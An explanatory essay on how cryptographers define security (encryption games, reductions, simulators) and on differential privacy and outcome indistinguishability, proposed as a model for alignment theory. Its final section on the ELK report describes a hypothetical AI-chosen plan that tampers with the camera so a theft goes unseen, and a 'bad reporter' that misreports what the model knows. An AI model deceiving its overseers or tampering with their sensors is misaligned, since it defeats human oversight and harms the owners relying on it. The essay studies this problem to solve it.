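# Cryptographic definitions as a model for theoretical AI alignment research

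## How cryptographers define security

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their builders and users intend. Most work on it is experimental, but a smaller, theoretical part uses definitions, proofs and counterexamples. Some of this theoretical work takes its method from cryptography, the study of how to protect messages and computations from people who want to read, forge or disrupt them.

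Cryptographers start by defining success mathematically. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), the opening slides of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the steps: define the task, model the adversary, define what a secure solution is, build one, and prove it secure under a stated assumption. The slides propose the same steps for questions of trust in machine learning. Sometimes researchers instead prove that no solution exists. They can then weaken the definition, weaken the adversary, or look for a new kind of assumption.

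The adversary is the party a security definition protects against. Cryptographers specify its goal, its access (what it may see, request or alter) and its computing power, but assume nothing about its strategy. A scheme that meets the definition therefore withstands even attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within the specified access and computing power.

### Ciphers trusted until broken

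Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the routine to 1982. He describes the field before then as one of schemes and attacks, in which someone proposed a cipher, others tried to break it, and the only reason to trust it was that clever people had tried and failed. Rogaway admits that this simplifies the history. Claude Shannon, for instance, had published a theory of secrecy in 1949. But nobody had yet said what an everyday encryption scheme, with a short key and an opponent with limited computing power, was supposed to achieve.

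It is hard to define what makes a cipher secure. Albrecht's lecture slides, *Definitions!*, go through several obvious candidates and show the problem with each. The first requires that an eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext (the encrypted text) cannot learn the key, but a "cipher" that outputs the message unchanged meets this requirement. The second requires that the eavesdropper cannot recover the plaintext (the original message), but a cipher that scrambles the first half and leaves the rest legible meets it. The third requires that the eavesdropper learn nothing about the plaintext, which is too strong because the length of a ciphertext reveals the length of the message. Even with an exception for length, a cipher that always turns the same block into the same output still fails. If Alice sends identical encrypted replies to a harmless question and an incriminating one, an eavesdropper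 who can guess her answer to the harmless question also learns her answer to the other.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, raised objections of this sort to the public-key encryption of their day. Those schemes used trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can feasibly invert. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) points out that a function that is hard to invert on a random number might be easy to invert on an English sentence, and that even where the whole message stays hidden, some fact about it may be easy to compute. Goldwasser and Micali compared the protection to a handkerchief over the face. The wearer's mother will still recognise him, and strangers can still see his height and hair colour. Partial facts matter in the game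 they wanted to make possible, poker over the telephone, because leaking even one card's suit spoils it.

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) calls an encryption scheme semantically secure if whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext could also have been computed without it. The formal definition compares two guessing tasks. In the first, the adversary knows only how probable each message is and has to guess some fact f(m) about a randomly drawn message m. Its best strategy is to name the most probable value. In the second, the adversary picks the function f itself, sees an encryption of m, and then guesses f(m). The scheme is secure if the ciphertext does not noticeably raise the rate of correct guesses. The adversary can pick any function, so f(m) could be the message itself, its last bit, or whether it contains a certain name.

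### The encryption game

Semantic security describes what people want from encryption, but it is awkward to use in proofs, which must cover every possible fact and every distribution of messages. The 1984 paper also contains a simpler definition, which cryptographers now usually present as a security game. This is a precisely specified contest between an adversary and a challenger, who runs the scheme. The single-challenge game goes as follows.

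1. The challenger draws a secret key at random and tosses a fair coin to get a bit b, either 0 or 1.
2. The adversary may ask for encryptions of any messages it likes, and the challenger supplies them.
3. The adversary submits two different messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger encrypts one of them, m₀ if b is 0 and m₁ if b is 1, and hands over the result.
5. The adversary may ask for more encryptions and then names a bit b′. It wins if b′ = b.

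An adversary that ignores everything and tosses its own coin wins half the time. Its advantage is how far it departs from that:

advantage = |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|

The advantage ranges from 0 to 1/2. We take the absolute value because reversing the answers of a reliably wrong adversary makes it reliably right. (Rogaway and others instead use the difference between two probabilities, which can reach 1 and, for this game, is twice the advantage defined above.) A scheme is secure if no allowed adversary has more than a tiny advantage.

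The definition deliberately lets the adversary choose both messages, although no real eavesdropper could. Rogaway calls a definition strong when the adversary's job looks easy, because a scheme that survives an easy attack also survives harder ones. An adversary that cannot tell which of two known messages was encrypted cannot read an unknown one. Step 3 requires the messages to be of equal length because length is the one thing that encryption cannot hide efficiently.

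The adversary can always win if the scheme is deterministic, meaning that it always encrypts a given message under a given key in the same way. The adversary asks for an encryption of m₀ in step 2 and compares it with the ciphertext it receives in step 4. It answers 0 if the two are equal and 1 otherwise. This answer is always right, because the receiver could not decrypt if two different messages shared a ciphertext. The adversary therefore wins with probability 1 and has advantage 1/2, the maximum, without needing to understand the cipher. In public-key encryption, it can even encrypt m₀ itself, because anybody can encrypt. Goldwasser and Micali concluded that no deterministic public-key scheme, including the plain form of the widely used RSA scheme, can meet their definition. Encryption has to use randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

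The one-time pad is at the other extreme. The key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit wherever the key has a 1. Let m₀ be 00 and m₁ be 11, and suppose the adversary receives 01. That ciphertext came from m₀ if the key was 01 and from m₁ if the key was 10, and the two keys were equally likely. For messages of any length, exactly one key turns a given message into a given ciphertext, so the ciphertext has the same distribution whichever message was encrypted. The adversary therefore guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2, and its advantage is 0 however fast its computer is.

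This calculation leaves out steps 2 and 5 because the one-time pad is secure for only one message. If the adversary can request another encryption under the same key, it can submit a string of zeros and receive the key itself, which raises its advantage from 0 to 1/2. Whether the pad is secure therefore depends on what access the adversary is given.

### Computing power, negligible advantage and reductions

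People want short keys that they can use many times, but with such keys an adversary's advantage cannot be exactly zero. The adversary can always guess the key and might be right, or it can try every key if it has enough time. Modern definitions therefore consider only adversaries with limited time and allow them a very small advantage.

Both limits refer to a security parameter, a number n such as the length of the key, which the designer raises to make attacks harder. An adversary counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial: for every power c, it lies below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. The chance of guessing an n-bit key at one try, 1/2ⁿ, is negligible. It falls below 1/n¹⁰ when n reaches 59 and stays below from then on. A chance of 1/n³ is not negligible.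 Albrecht explains why the line runs there. An adversary that repeats an attack m times multiplies its chance of success by at most m, and a polynomial times a negligible quantity is still negligible, so patience alone does not turn a failing attack into a working one. (Some cryptographers prefer to state actual running times and probabilities, which matters when somebody has to vouch for one particular system.)

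Nobody can prove unconditionally that every efficient adversary fails against a practical public-key scheme, because complexity theory lacks the necessary lower bounds. Cryptographers instead use a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. The 1984 scheme is simple enough to show how a reduction works.

The receiver picks two large primes and publishes their product N. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder when some x² is divided by N. Among the numbers that pass a certain easy test, half are squares and half are non-squares, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell them apart without the two primes. The receiver also publishes one non-square y that passes the test. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends x² modulo N. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends y·x² modulo N instead.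 With the toy values N = 77 and y = 6, choosing x = 2 gives 4 for a 0 and 24 for a 1, while choosing x = 5 gives 25 and 73. The receiver knows that 77 is 7 times 11, and decrypts by checking whether the remainder modulo 7 is a square modulo 7. Both 4 and 25 leave 4, which is a square, so they decrypt to 0. Both 24 and 73 leave 3, which is not a square, so they decrypt to 1.

Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of some m₀ from encryptions of some m₁, meaning it outputs 1 more often on one than on the other, by a gap of ε. Changing m₀ into m₁ one bit at a time takes at most ℓ steps for messages of ℓ bits, so at least one step must account for a gap of ε/ℓ or more. Trial encryptions will reveal which step it is. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. To test whether a number z is a square, one can encrypt the bits that the two messages share, put z in the place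 where they differ, and give the result to the adversary. If z is a square, the adversary receives an encryption of one message, and if not, of the other, so it outputs 1 more often in one case than in the other. The adversary can therefore be used to tell squares from non-squares better than chance, by an amount proportional to ε/ℓ. If ε is not negligible, neither is this amount, which contradicts the assumption that telling squares from non-squares is hard.

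The scheme is secure only if the assumption is true. If someone found a fast way to recognise squares, the scheme would be insecure, even though the proof would still be correct. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan present this as a gain in either case, quoting Micali: "Either way, science wins." That is less comforting to someone whose messages depend on the scheme, but a reduction does let people study one old problem in number theory instead of each new cipher afresh.

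### Trusted parties and simulators

The encryption game is an indistinguishability definition, under which a system is secure if no allowed adversary can tell two situations apart. The other main style of definition compares the real system with an ideal one. According to *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on the technique, this approach underlies semantic security, zero-knowledge proofs (which convince someone of a claim and reveal nothing else) and secure multiparty computation, in which several people compute a joint result from private inputs.

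In a standard example from Stanford University's *Secure Multiparty Computation* (2004), four people, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, want to know their average salary, but none of them will reveal their own salary to the others or to an arbitrator. If they had someone they all trusted, each could privately tell that person their salary, and the person would announce the average and forget the rest. This description of perfect behaviour is the ideal specification, and the imagined setting is the ideal world. Under a simulation-based definition, a real protocol is secure if whatever an adversary achieves against it could also be achieved in the ideal world.

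The following protocol works without the trusted person. Alice picks a secret random number between 0 and 999,999, adds her salary and passes the sum privately to Bob. Bob adds his salary and passes the new sum to Carol, who adds hers and passes it to Dave, who adds his and returns it to Alice. Everyone keeps only the last six digits of each sum. Alice subtracts her random number, adds 1,000,000 if the result is negative, divides by four and announces the average. With salaries of 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000 and the random number 812,000, Bob receives 852,000, Carol 902,000 and Dave 962,000. Alice gets back 32,000, recovers the total of 220,000 and announces 55,000.

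Bob saw one number from Alice and, at the end, the average. Because of Alice's random number, the number he received was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999,999. Someone in the ideal world, who knows only Bob's salary and the average, could produce an equally realistic record of what Bob saw by drawing a random number from the same range and writing the average beside it. A procedure that does this is called a simulator. Since it needs only what the ideal world supplies, Bob learned nothing more by taking part in the protocol. Similar simulators exist for the other three participants.

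The protocol fails, however, if Alice and Carol compare notes. Alice sent 852,000 and Carol received 902,000, so they can tell that Bob earns 50,000. In the ideal world, they would learn from the average only that Bob and Dave earn 120,000 between them, so no simulator could produce Bob's salary. The protocol also differs from the ideal world in a way unrelated to privacy, because Alice can announce a false average, which the trusted person would never do. A common remedy for the collusion is for each person to split their salary into random shares that add up to it and distribute the shares. IEEE Digital Privacy's *What Is Multiparty Computation?* illustrates this with a nurse's salary of $100,000.

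Some information leaks even in the ideal world. Three of the four people can always pool their salaries and subtract them from the total to get the fourth. A simulation-based definition allows this leak, because anyone who publishes an average among four people has accepted it. The guarantee is relative to the ideal specification, so a perfectly secure protocol will reproduce any mistake in it.

For basic encryption, the two styles agree. In the ideal world, the adversary learns only the length of the message. Reyzin, in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, defines encryption as semantically secure if, for every efficient adversary that sees the ciphertext, there is an efficient algorithm that computes facts about the message without seeing the ciphertext and succeeds with at most negligibly lower probability.

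Suppose first that a scheme is secure in the encryption game. A simulator can imitate an adversary without seeing the ciphertext by generating its own key, encrypting a string of zeros as long as the message, and running the adversary on the result. If the adversary did noticeably better on the real ciphertext, someone could use it to tell an encryption of the message from an encryption of the zeros, and so win the game by submitting those two. (Goldwasser and Micali's proof also covers facts that no algorithm can compute from the message, which takes more work.) Now suppose that an adversary can win the game with some pair m₀ and m₁. Let the message be one of these two with equal probability, and let the fact to guess be which one it is. The adversary is right more than half the time when it sees the ciphertext, which no simulator can match without it, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

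In an MIT thesis, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, Sloan (1986) compared a third definition, by Andrew Yao, with the earlier two and found all three essentially equivalent. The definitions look very different but single out the same schemes, which is some evidence that they capture the intended notion and not an accident of wording. Definitions do not agree in this way for every task. Rogaway finds simulation natural for zero knowledge but doubts that it matches any intuitive goal when cryptographers use it to define other tasks, such as secure key distribution.

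### Completeness and soundness

Encryption protects a secret, but some other cryptographic systems protect someone's judgement. In these systems, a prover makes a claim, and a verifier with less knowledge or computing power decides whether to accept it. The security definition requires both completeness, meaning that an honest prover can get true claims accepted, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest prover cannot get false claims accepted except with some small probability. Both are needed because a verifier that accepts every claim is complete, and one that rejects every claim is sound.

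One example uses the squares and non-squares from the encryption scheme. A prover who knows the two primes claims that y is not a square modulo N. The verifier picks a random x, secretly tosses a coin to choose between x² and y·x², sends the result, and asks which it was. If the claim is true, x² is a square and y·x² is not, so the prover can always tell which was sent, a property called completeness. If the claim is false, both are random squares and any prover can only guess. It then passes one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability below one in a million. This property is called soundness, and its definition treats the prover as the adversary and places no limit on its computing power.

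The completeness and soundness requirements need not be equally strict. For machine-learning models that prove their own answers correct, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan require completeness only on most inputs from some distribution, but soundness on every input. Soundness is stricter because a model that can prove a wrong answer defeats the purpose of requiring proofs, while one that sometimes fails to prove a right answer is only a nuisance.

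### Repairing a definition

A scheme can meet its definition and still be unsafe if the definition leaves out something that real attackers do. The 1984 definition assumed a passive adversary who taps the line, reads and computes. Real attackers also tamper with messages and watch how the receiver reacts, and the scheme that came with the definition does badly against them. Multiplying a ciphertext number by the public y turns an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1 and vice versa, so an attacker can flip any bit of a message without being able to read it. In the toy version, 24 encrypts a 1, and multiplying it by 6 gives 67 modulo 77, which encrypts a 0.

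Cryptographers repaired the definition by giving the adversary more access. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, it may also request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it received in step 4, because decrypting that one would win the game immediately. The adversary can now break the 1984 scheme by flipping one bit of the step 4 ciphertext, requesting the decryption of the result, and flipping the bit back to recover the message. This raises its advantage from negligible to 1/2, although the scheme has not changed. Albrecht sketches a proof that a scheme resists chosen-ciphertext attack if it resists chosen-plaintext attack and nobody can forge a valid ciphertext. He concludes that there is no confidentiality without integrity, though textbooks habitually list the two as separate goals.

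A security definition can be flawed because of a single clause. In the 1990s Rogaway and Mihir Bellare defined security for protocols that give two parties a fresh shared key. The adversary could interfere with every message and, as its last move, had to tell a real key from a random one. Charles Rackoff then produced a protocol that satisfied the definition but was unsafe for some applications that would use the key. Bellare and Rogaway traced the fault to the rule that the test had to come last, and dropped that rule. Rogaway concludes that first attempts at a complicated definition will usually contain poor choices or errors, but that these do not greatly reduce the value of a good definition.

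A definition can also fail because people cannot prove enough with it. Jaeger (2023), in *Let Attackers Program Ideal Models*, asks whether a definition meaningfully models the real use and goal, whether it is strong enough that larger protocols built from the scheme are secure, and whether it is weak enough that schemes which ought to count as secure satisfy it. He applies these tests to simulation-based definitions that he and Nirvan Tyagi published in 2020 for adaptive compromise, where an attacker faces many users and decides as it goes along whose secrets to steal. For most definitions, a short argument shows that security for one user implies security for many, but he could not find one for these. He also could not handle two components that shared one idealised hash function. This is a problem of composition, which concerns whether guarantees survive when systems run together.

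In both cases, the cause was that the simulator controlled the hash function completely, so one step of a proof left nothing of it for the next step to use. Jaeger's revised version leaves the function in place, lets both the simulator and the adversary set some of its values, and fixes the simulator before the adversary. The missing proofs then work, and the earlier positive results still hold with at most small changes. He says he has no counterexample showing that the old definitions are hopeless.

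### The definition as a contribution

Rogaway considers definitions the main product of cryptography. He argues that they outlast the schemes and that hardly anyone reads the proofs. He thinks a definition can be worth having even without a theorem, because it lets people say precisely what they need and notice what they have overlooked.

His best example is authenticated encryption, which keeps a message private and also assures the receiver of where it came from. Practitioners had wanted this for decades. Privacy and authenticity each had a definition, and people assumed they could simply do both. But some ways of combining them don't work, and until about 2000 nobody had defined what the combination should achieve. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency released an efficient scheme called dual counter mode. Rogaway read it and broke it in less than a day, and Pompiliu Donescu,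 Virgil Gligor and David Wagner separately did the same. Rogaway credits the definition, because anyone who had understood it could see that the scheme would not work. He is an interested party, and the people who broke the scheme were specialists in the problem, so we can't tell from this story how much the definition helped them and how much their own skill did. Still, the story fits the deterministic encryption example above, where the attack follows almost directly from the rules of the game.

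He thinks a definition can be precise and still not be worth making. Much early work went into entity authentication, a protocol after which Alice knows that Bob was present a moment ago. He came to think this goal nearly pointless, since Bob may have left by the time she knows it. He judges a definition by whether other people use it and say interesting things with it, which can only be known afterwards. Definitions also influence a field in ways its members may not notice. The early ones all used the language of polynomials and negligible functions, which was natural to theorists but, in his account, helped drive practitioners away.

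Rogaway wrote the essay for a general computer science conference, hoping to help "infect" some other area with the definitional viewpoint. He wrote that he was guessing, without particular evidence, that definitions could do for other parts of computer science what they had done for cryptography.

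## Differential privacy as a replacement for an unattainable ideal

Statistical agencies, hospitals and companies publish figures computed from their databases about people, and they want these figures to inform users about the population without exposing anyone in it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) starts from a standard for this that the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977. It requires that anything a user of the database can learn about a person, someone could also learn without access to the database. This is close to semantic security, with the database in place of the ciphertext. Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's standard.

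Dalenius did not expect this ideal to be met. Fienberg and McIntyre report in *Data Swapping* (2005) that he treated disclosure as probabilistic and thought essentially every release carries some risk of it. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) adopted his definition of disclosure but warned US agencies against trying to eliminate the risk. Statisticians therefore already knew that they had to trade privacy against usefulness, but they mostly lacked a precise definition of the adversary. For instance, Dalenius and Steven Reiss proposed swapping sensitive values between records while keeping certain published totals the same. They counted a person's value as protected if at least one other database would give the same totals and a different value for that person, but an adversary who knows one extra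 fact may be able to rule that other database out.

### Why a useful database cannot meet the goal

In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The adversary learns little from this alone, but if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, the adversary learns that Gross is 64 inches tall, even if her own record is not in the database.

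The proof extends this to any useful database. It compares an adversary who can query the database with a simulator that cannot, and gives both the same auxiliary information from another source. Suppose the database answers four yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, the answers are 0110, and a sensitive fact about someone, written in bits, is 1010. A person who knows both strings flips the bits of the secret where the answers have a 1, and gives the result, 1100, to both the adversary and the simulator. This is a one-time pad with the database's answers as the key. The simulator sees only 1100 and can learn nothing about the secret from it, while the adversary can query the database for the key and recover 1010.

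Real answers are not perfectly random, and the database may add noise to them. To handle imperfect randomness, the proof uses a randomness extractor, which turns a long string that is hard to guess into a shorter, nearly uniform one. For noisy answers, it uses a fuzzy extractor, which lets two people with slightly different versions of the answers derive the same key. Limiting the adversary's computing power doesn't prevent the attack, because it takes little computation whenever the secret is easy to find in the data.

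Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that this adversary is "arguably contrived", since someone who has seen the data must prepare the hint. But they argue that the problem arises from the database being useful, because anything new it tells its users supplies a key to the hint. A database that returned only random noise would meet Dalenius's goal.

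Encryption avoids this problem because only the recipient has the decryption key, so a ciphertext can be useful to the recipient but useless to an eavesdropper. With a database, the user and the adversary are the same person. Secure multiparty computation avoids the problem by allowing whatever the agreed result reveals, as when the four people computed their average salary. Dwork instead asks which results are safe to publish.

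### The database with and without one person

Gross loses her privacy in the example whether or not she is in the database. Dwork therefore replaced the absolute goal with a relative one: including a person's record in the database should make little difference to what happens to her.

Let K be a randomised procedure that takes a data set and produces an output, such as a noisy average. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one element, and for every set S of possible outputs,

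Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent. The inequality also holds with D₁ and D₂ exchanged, which limits how far the record can lower a probability. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, her presence in it hardly changes her chances of coverage.

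The definition places no limit on the adversary's computing power or auxiliary information. Any conclusion the adversary might draw corresponds to the set S of outputs that would lead to it, and the bound holds for every S. Auxiliary information affects how likely the adversary thinks D₁ and D₂ are beforehand, but seeing the output changes the odds between them by a factor of at most e^ε.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, shows how this works. A surveyor asks 10,000 people whether they have evaded tax. Each person privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. If two data sets differ only in one person's true answer, the probability of any response differs between them by a factor of at most 3,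 so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

If an adversary thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a respondent evaded tax, a "yes" raises it to about 43 per cent (odds of 3 to 4). The adversary has learned something, but the respondent can still plausibly attribute the answer to the coin.

The surveyor can still estimate the total. If a share p of the respondents are evaders, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 3,500 people say "yes", the estimate for p is 20 per cent, and the coin tosses typically cause an error of a little under one percentage point, or about 87 people.

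A data holder who knows the true answers can give a much more accurate count by adding noise only to the total. One person changes a count by at most 1, and Dwork shows that noise from a two-sided exponential distribution with scale 1/ε is therefore enough for ε-differential privacy. At the same ε, the count is typically wrong by about one person, regardless of the size of the database. But respondents must trust whoever holds the data.

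### Adding up the epsilons

People appear in many databases, and analysts ask many questions. Suppose one release satisfies the definition with ε₁ and another with ε₂, each using fresh randomness. The probability of a particular pair of outputs is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. A person's record changes these by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The epsilons therefore add. This rule, called basic composition, holds even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

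If the surveyor asks the tax question twice, with new coin tosses, an evader says "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and anyone else with probability 1/16. The ratio is now 9, and the adversary's 20 per cent suspicion rises to 69 per cent after two yeses. After ten rounds the ratio can reach 59,049, which leaves almost no protection. A data holder therefore has to set a total for ε and stop answering questions once that total is reached.

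The sum is an upper limit, and the true loss may be smaller. Dwork's example is a histogram that counts people in k categories. Adding one person changes only one of the counts, so the noise needed for a single question protects the whole histogram. Treating the counts as k separate questions and adding up the losses would require k times as much noise on each count.

### Harms that the guarantee allows

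Differential privacy would not have protected Gross's height. The average height of Lithuanian women barely depends on any one woman, so a differentially private database can publish it quite accurately, and the adversary can still subtract two inches. Dwork says that bad disclosures can still occur. Differential privacy guarantees only that a person's own record will not cause such a disclosure, and that she could not have prevented it by withholding or falsifying her data.

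The same applies to anything learned from the data about people in general. If a medical database shows that people with a certain condition make expensive insurance claims, an insurer who knows that a customer has the condition may refuse to cover her. This harms her whether or not she took part in the study. It is hard to see how a privacy definition could rule out this kind of harm without preventing the study from finding anything. But a person who hears that a database is "private" may well expect to be protected from such harm.

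Groups also get less protection than individuals. For c people the factor is e^(cε), which at ε = 0.1 is about 1.65 for a family of five and 22,000 for a hundred people. Dwork intends this, because the database is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

The definition also doesn't set a maximum for ε. Rogaway likewise lets the user of a cryptographic scheme decide how large an advantage is acceptable.

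### Outcome indistinguishability

The difficulty is different for prediction, where the obvious ideal is for predicted probabilities to be close to the true ones. A program may say that a patient has a 70 per cent chance of surviving for five years, but the patient will either survive or not, and nobody can rerun those five years to measure the frequency. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that we never see the true probabilities and cannot even tell whether they exist. Every outcome might be fixed in advance by facts we can't observe or calculations we can't perform.

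They consider a version of this ideal in which a distinguisher, an algorithm that tries to tell two situations apart, sees a real outcome together with either the true probability or the predicted one. They reject it as too demanding, because some very simple distinguishers fail to tell the difference only when the predictions are statistically close to the truth. Nobody could run the test either, because it requires the true probabilities as input.

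Outcome indistinguishability compares outcomes instead. Pick a random person i. In the real case, the distinguisher receives i and what actually happened. In the simulated case, it receives i and the result of a biased coin toss that uses the predicted probability. The predictor satisfies the definition if, for every distinguisher A in a chosen class,

|Pr[A = 1 in the real case] − Pr[A = 1 in the simulated case]| ≤ ε

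This ε limits a difference between probabilities, whereas the ε of differential privacy limits a ratio. The distinguisher is the adversary here, although in practice it might be an auditor trying to show that the model is wrong.

Suppose that half the patients in a hospital are women, that 70 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men survive, and that the program predicts 50 per cent for everyone. The program is calibrated, meaning that among people given a prediction of 50 per cent, half survive. But a distinguisher that outputs 1 only for a woman who survived can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, because it outputs 1 with probability 0.35 on real outcomes and 0.25 on simulated ones.

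Dwork and colleagues define four levels of the guarantee, which they illustrate with a medical board auditing such a program:

1. The board sees only patients and outcomes.
2. It also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients.
3. It may ask for predictions about any patient it likes, including invented ones.
4. It may read the program's code.

Extra access can reveal errors that the board would otherwise miss. Suppose the program predicts an 80 per cent chance of survival for half the patients and 20 per cent for the other half, but has the two groups swapped. If the board cannot work out from the files who belongs to which group, it may notice nothing at level 1, since half of all patients survive in both reality and simulation. At level 2 it can check how often a patient both has a prediction of 80 per cent and survives, which happens with probability 0.1 in reality and 0.4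 in simulation.

The first two levels are equivalent to conditions from research on algorithmic fairness. Level 1 corresponds to multi-accuracy, which requires predictions to be right on average within each of many subgroups, and level 2 to multi-calibration, which requires calibration within each subgroup. At these levels a predictor need not be much more complex than the distinguishers, however complicated nature is. Dwork and colleagues build predictors by repeated correction. Whenever a distinguisher finds a gap, they adjust the predictions in the direction it reveals. Each adjustment brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process must end after a limited number of rounds.

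The predictor can need far more computation at level 3, because a distinguisher can use some of its predictions to check others. Suppose the outcomes in one group of patients depend on a moderately hard calculation, and those in a second group depend on a harder one that becomes easy for anyone who can look up answers to the first. The distinguisher can then check predictions for the second group by asking the predictor about the first. With a long chain of such groups, a fast distinguisher can force the predictor to solve a problem that the distinguisher could not solve alone. Some cases therefore have no efficient predictor, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count tightly connected groups in networks.

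Dwork and colleagues take this as scientific support for letting auditors query risk-prediction programs, such as those used in courts, instead of only giving them past predictions. The result shows that queries can make an audit much stronger for the same computing effort. But its hard cases are artificial, so we can't infer from it how much queries would reveal about a particular court's software.

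A predictor can pass every efficient test and still be wrong about everyone. The 1984 encryption scheme could supply an example. Let the "people" be numbers, half of them squares modulo N and half not, and let the outcome be whether a number is a square. A predictor that always answers 1/2 is off by 1/2 on every number, the largest error it can make without favouring the wrong answer, yet no efficient distinguisher can refute it if squares are hard to recognise. Anyone who learns the two prime factors of N can refute it immediately. New information about people can similarly show that a medical or credit model is wrong, and Dwork and colleagues propose resuming the corrections when it arrives.

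### Choosing a second ideal

Dwork responded to the impossibility result by weakening the goal and leaving the adversary unrestricted. The adversary in the proof is contrived, so she could instead have kept Dalenius's goal and considered only adversaries with realistic auxiliary information. But the data holder would then have to foresee everything anyone might later learn from other sources, and the guarantee would fail if the forecast was wrong. Outcome indistinguishability changes the goal and also restricts the adversary to a chosen class of distinguishers, so its value depends on which distinguishers the class includes.

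In both cases, the way the ideal failed suggests what to compare instead. Gross's height can leak even without her record, which suggests comparing what happens with and without it. True probabilities can't be observed, but outcomes can, so the comparison can use outcomes. The impossibility proof ruled out further attempts to perfect the original goal, though it did not force Dwork to choose differential privacy.

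Differential privacy can't use the standard from encryption, where the adversary's advantage must be negligible. Suppose we required ε to be negligible in the number of people, n. We can turn any database into any other of the same size by replacing one record at a time, which changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^(nε) in total. If ε is negligible, this factor is close to 1, so the output is almost the same whatever the data are. We want this from a ciphertext, but a statistic that barely depends on the data is useless. Differential privacy has to let some information through, so it needs a measure of privacy loss that people can debate and add up across analyses.

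Outcome indistinguishability is doing well by Rogaway's test, which is whether other people use a definition. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses it to organise a survey of how to measure calibration error, though it finds that no single measure yet has all the desired properties. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows how to build deterministic predictors that pass any finite collection of indistinguishability tests, at close to the best possible rate. Complexity theory has benefited in turn. According to *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), multi-accuracy was a rediscovery of a condition that complexity theorists already had, and adding a form of calibration to it yields stronger theorems about how random something looks to an observer with limited computing power.

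## Builder and breaker in the ELK report

Cryptographers can state precisely what encryption should achieve, and Dwork did the same for privacy. Alignment researchers often can't yet state their goals as precisely. Some work on them by proposing solutions and looking for ways these could fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which concentrates on alignment theory, described this approach in detail in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train an AI model to report what it has worked out about the world when people cannot check its answers, a problem they call ELK. Their method is a builder-breaker game in which one side proposes an algorithm, the other describes a case where it fails, and they repeat the process.

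### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the machines well enough to stop a clever thief, so they train an AI to do it. The AI's main component is a predictor, which uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video scores best.

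Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One may keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and puts a convincing picture in front of the camera. The two predicted videos look the same, so people rate them equally. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might still get around the extra cameras, and the owners would be using them to protect the diamond from their own security system.

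To predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft, the predictor must somehow represent the picture in front of the lens in its calculations. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, another part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" With an honest reporter, people could reject any plan for which the answer was no, even if they didn't know how the tampering worked.

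### Three rounds of the game

Each round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

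Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with a new test case or the builder with a new strategy.

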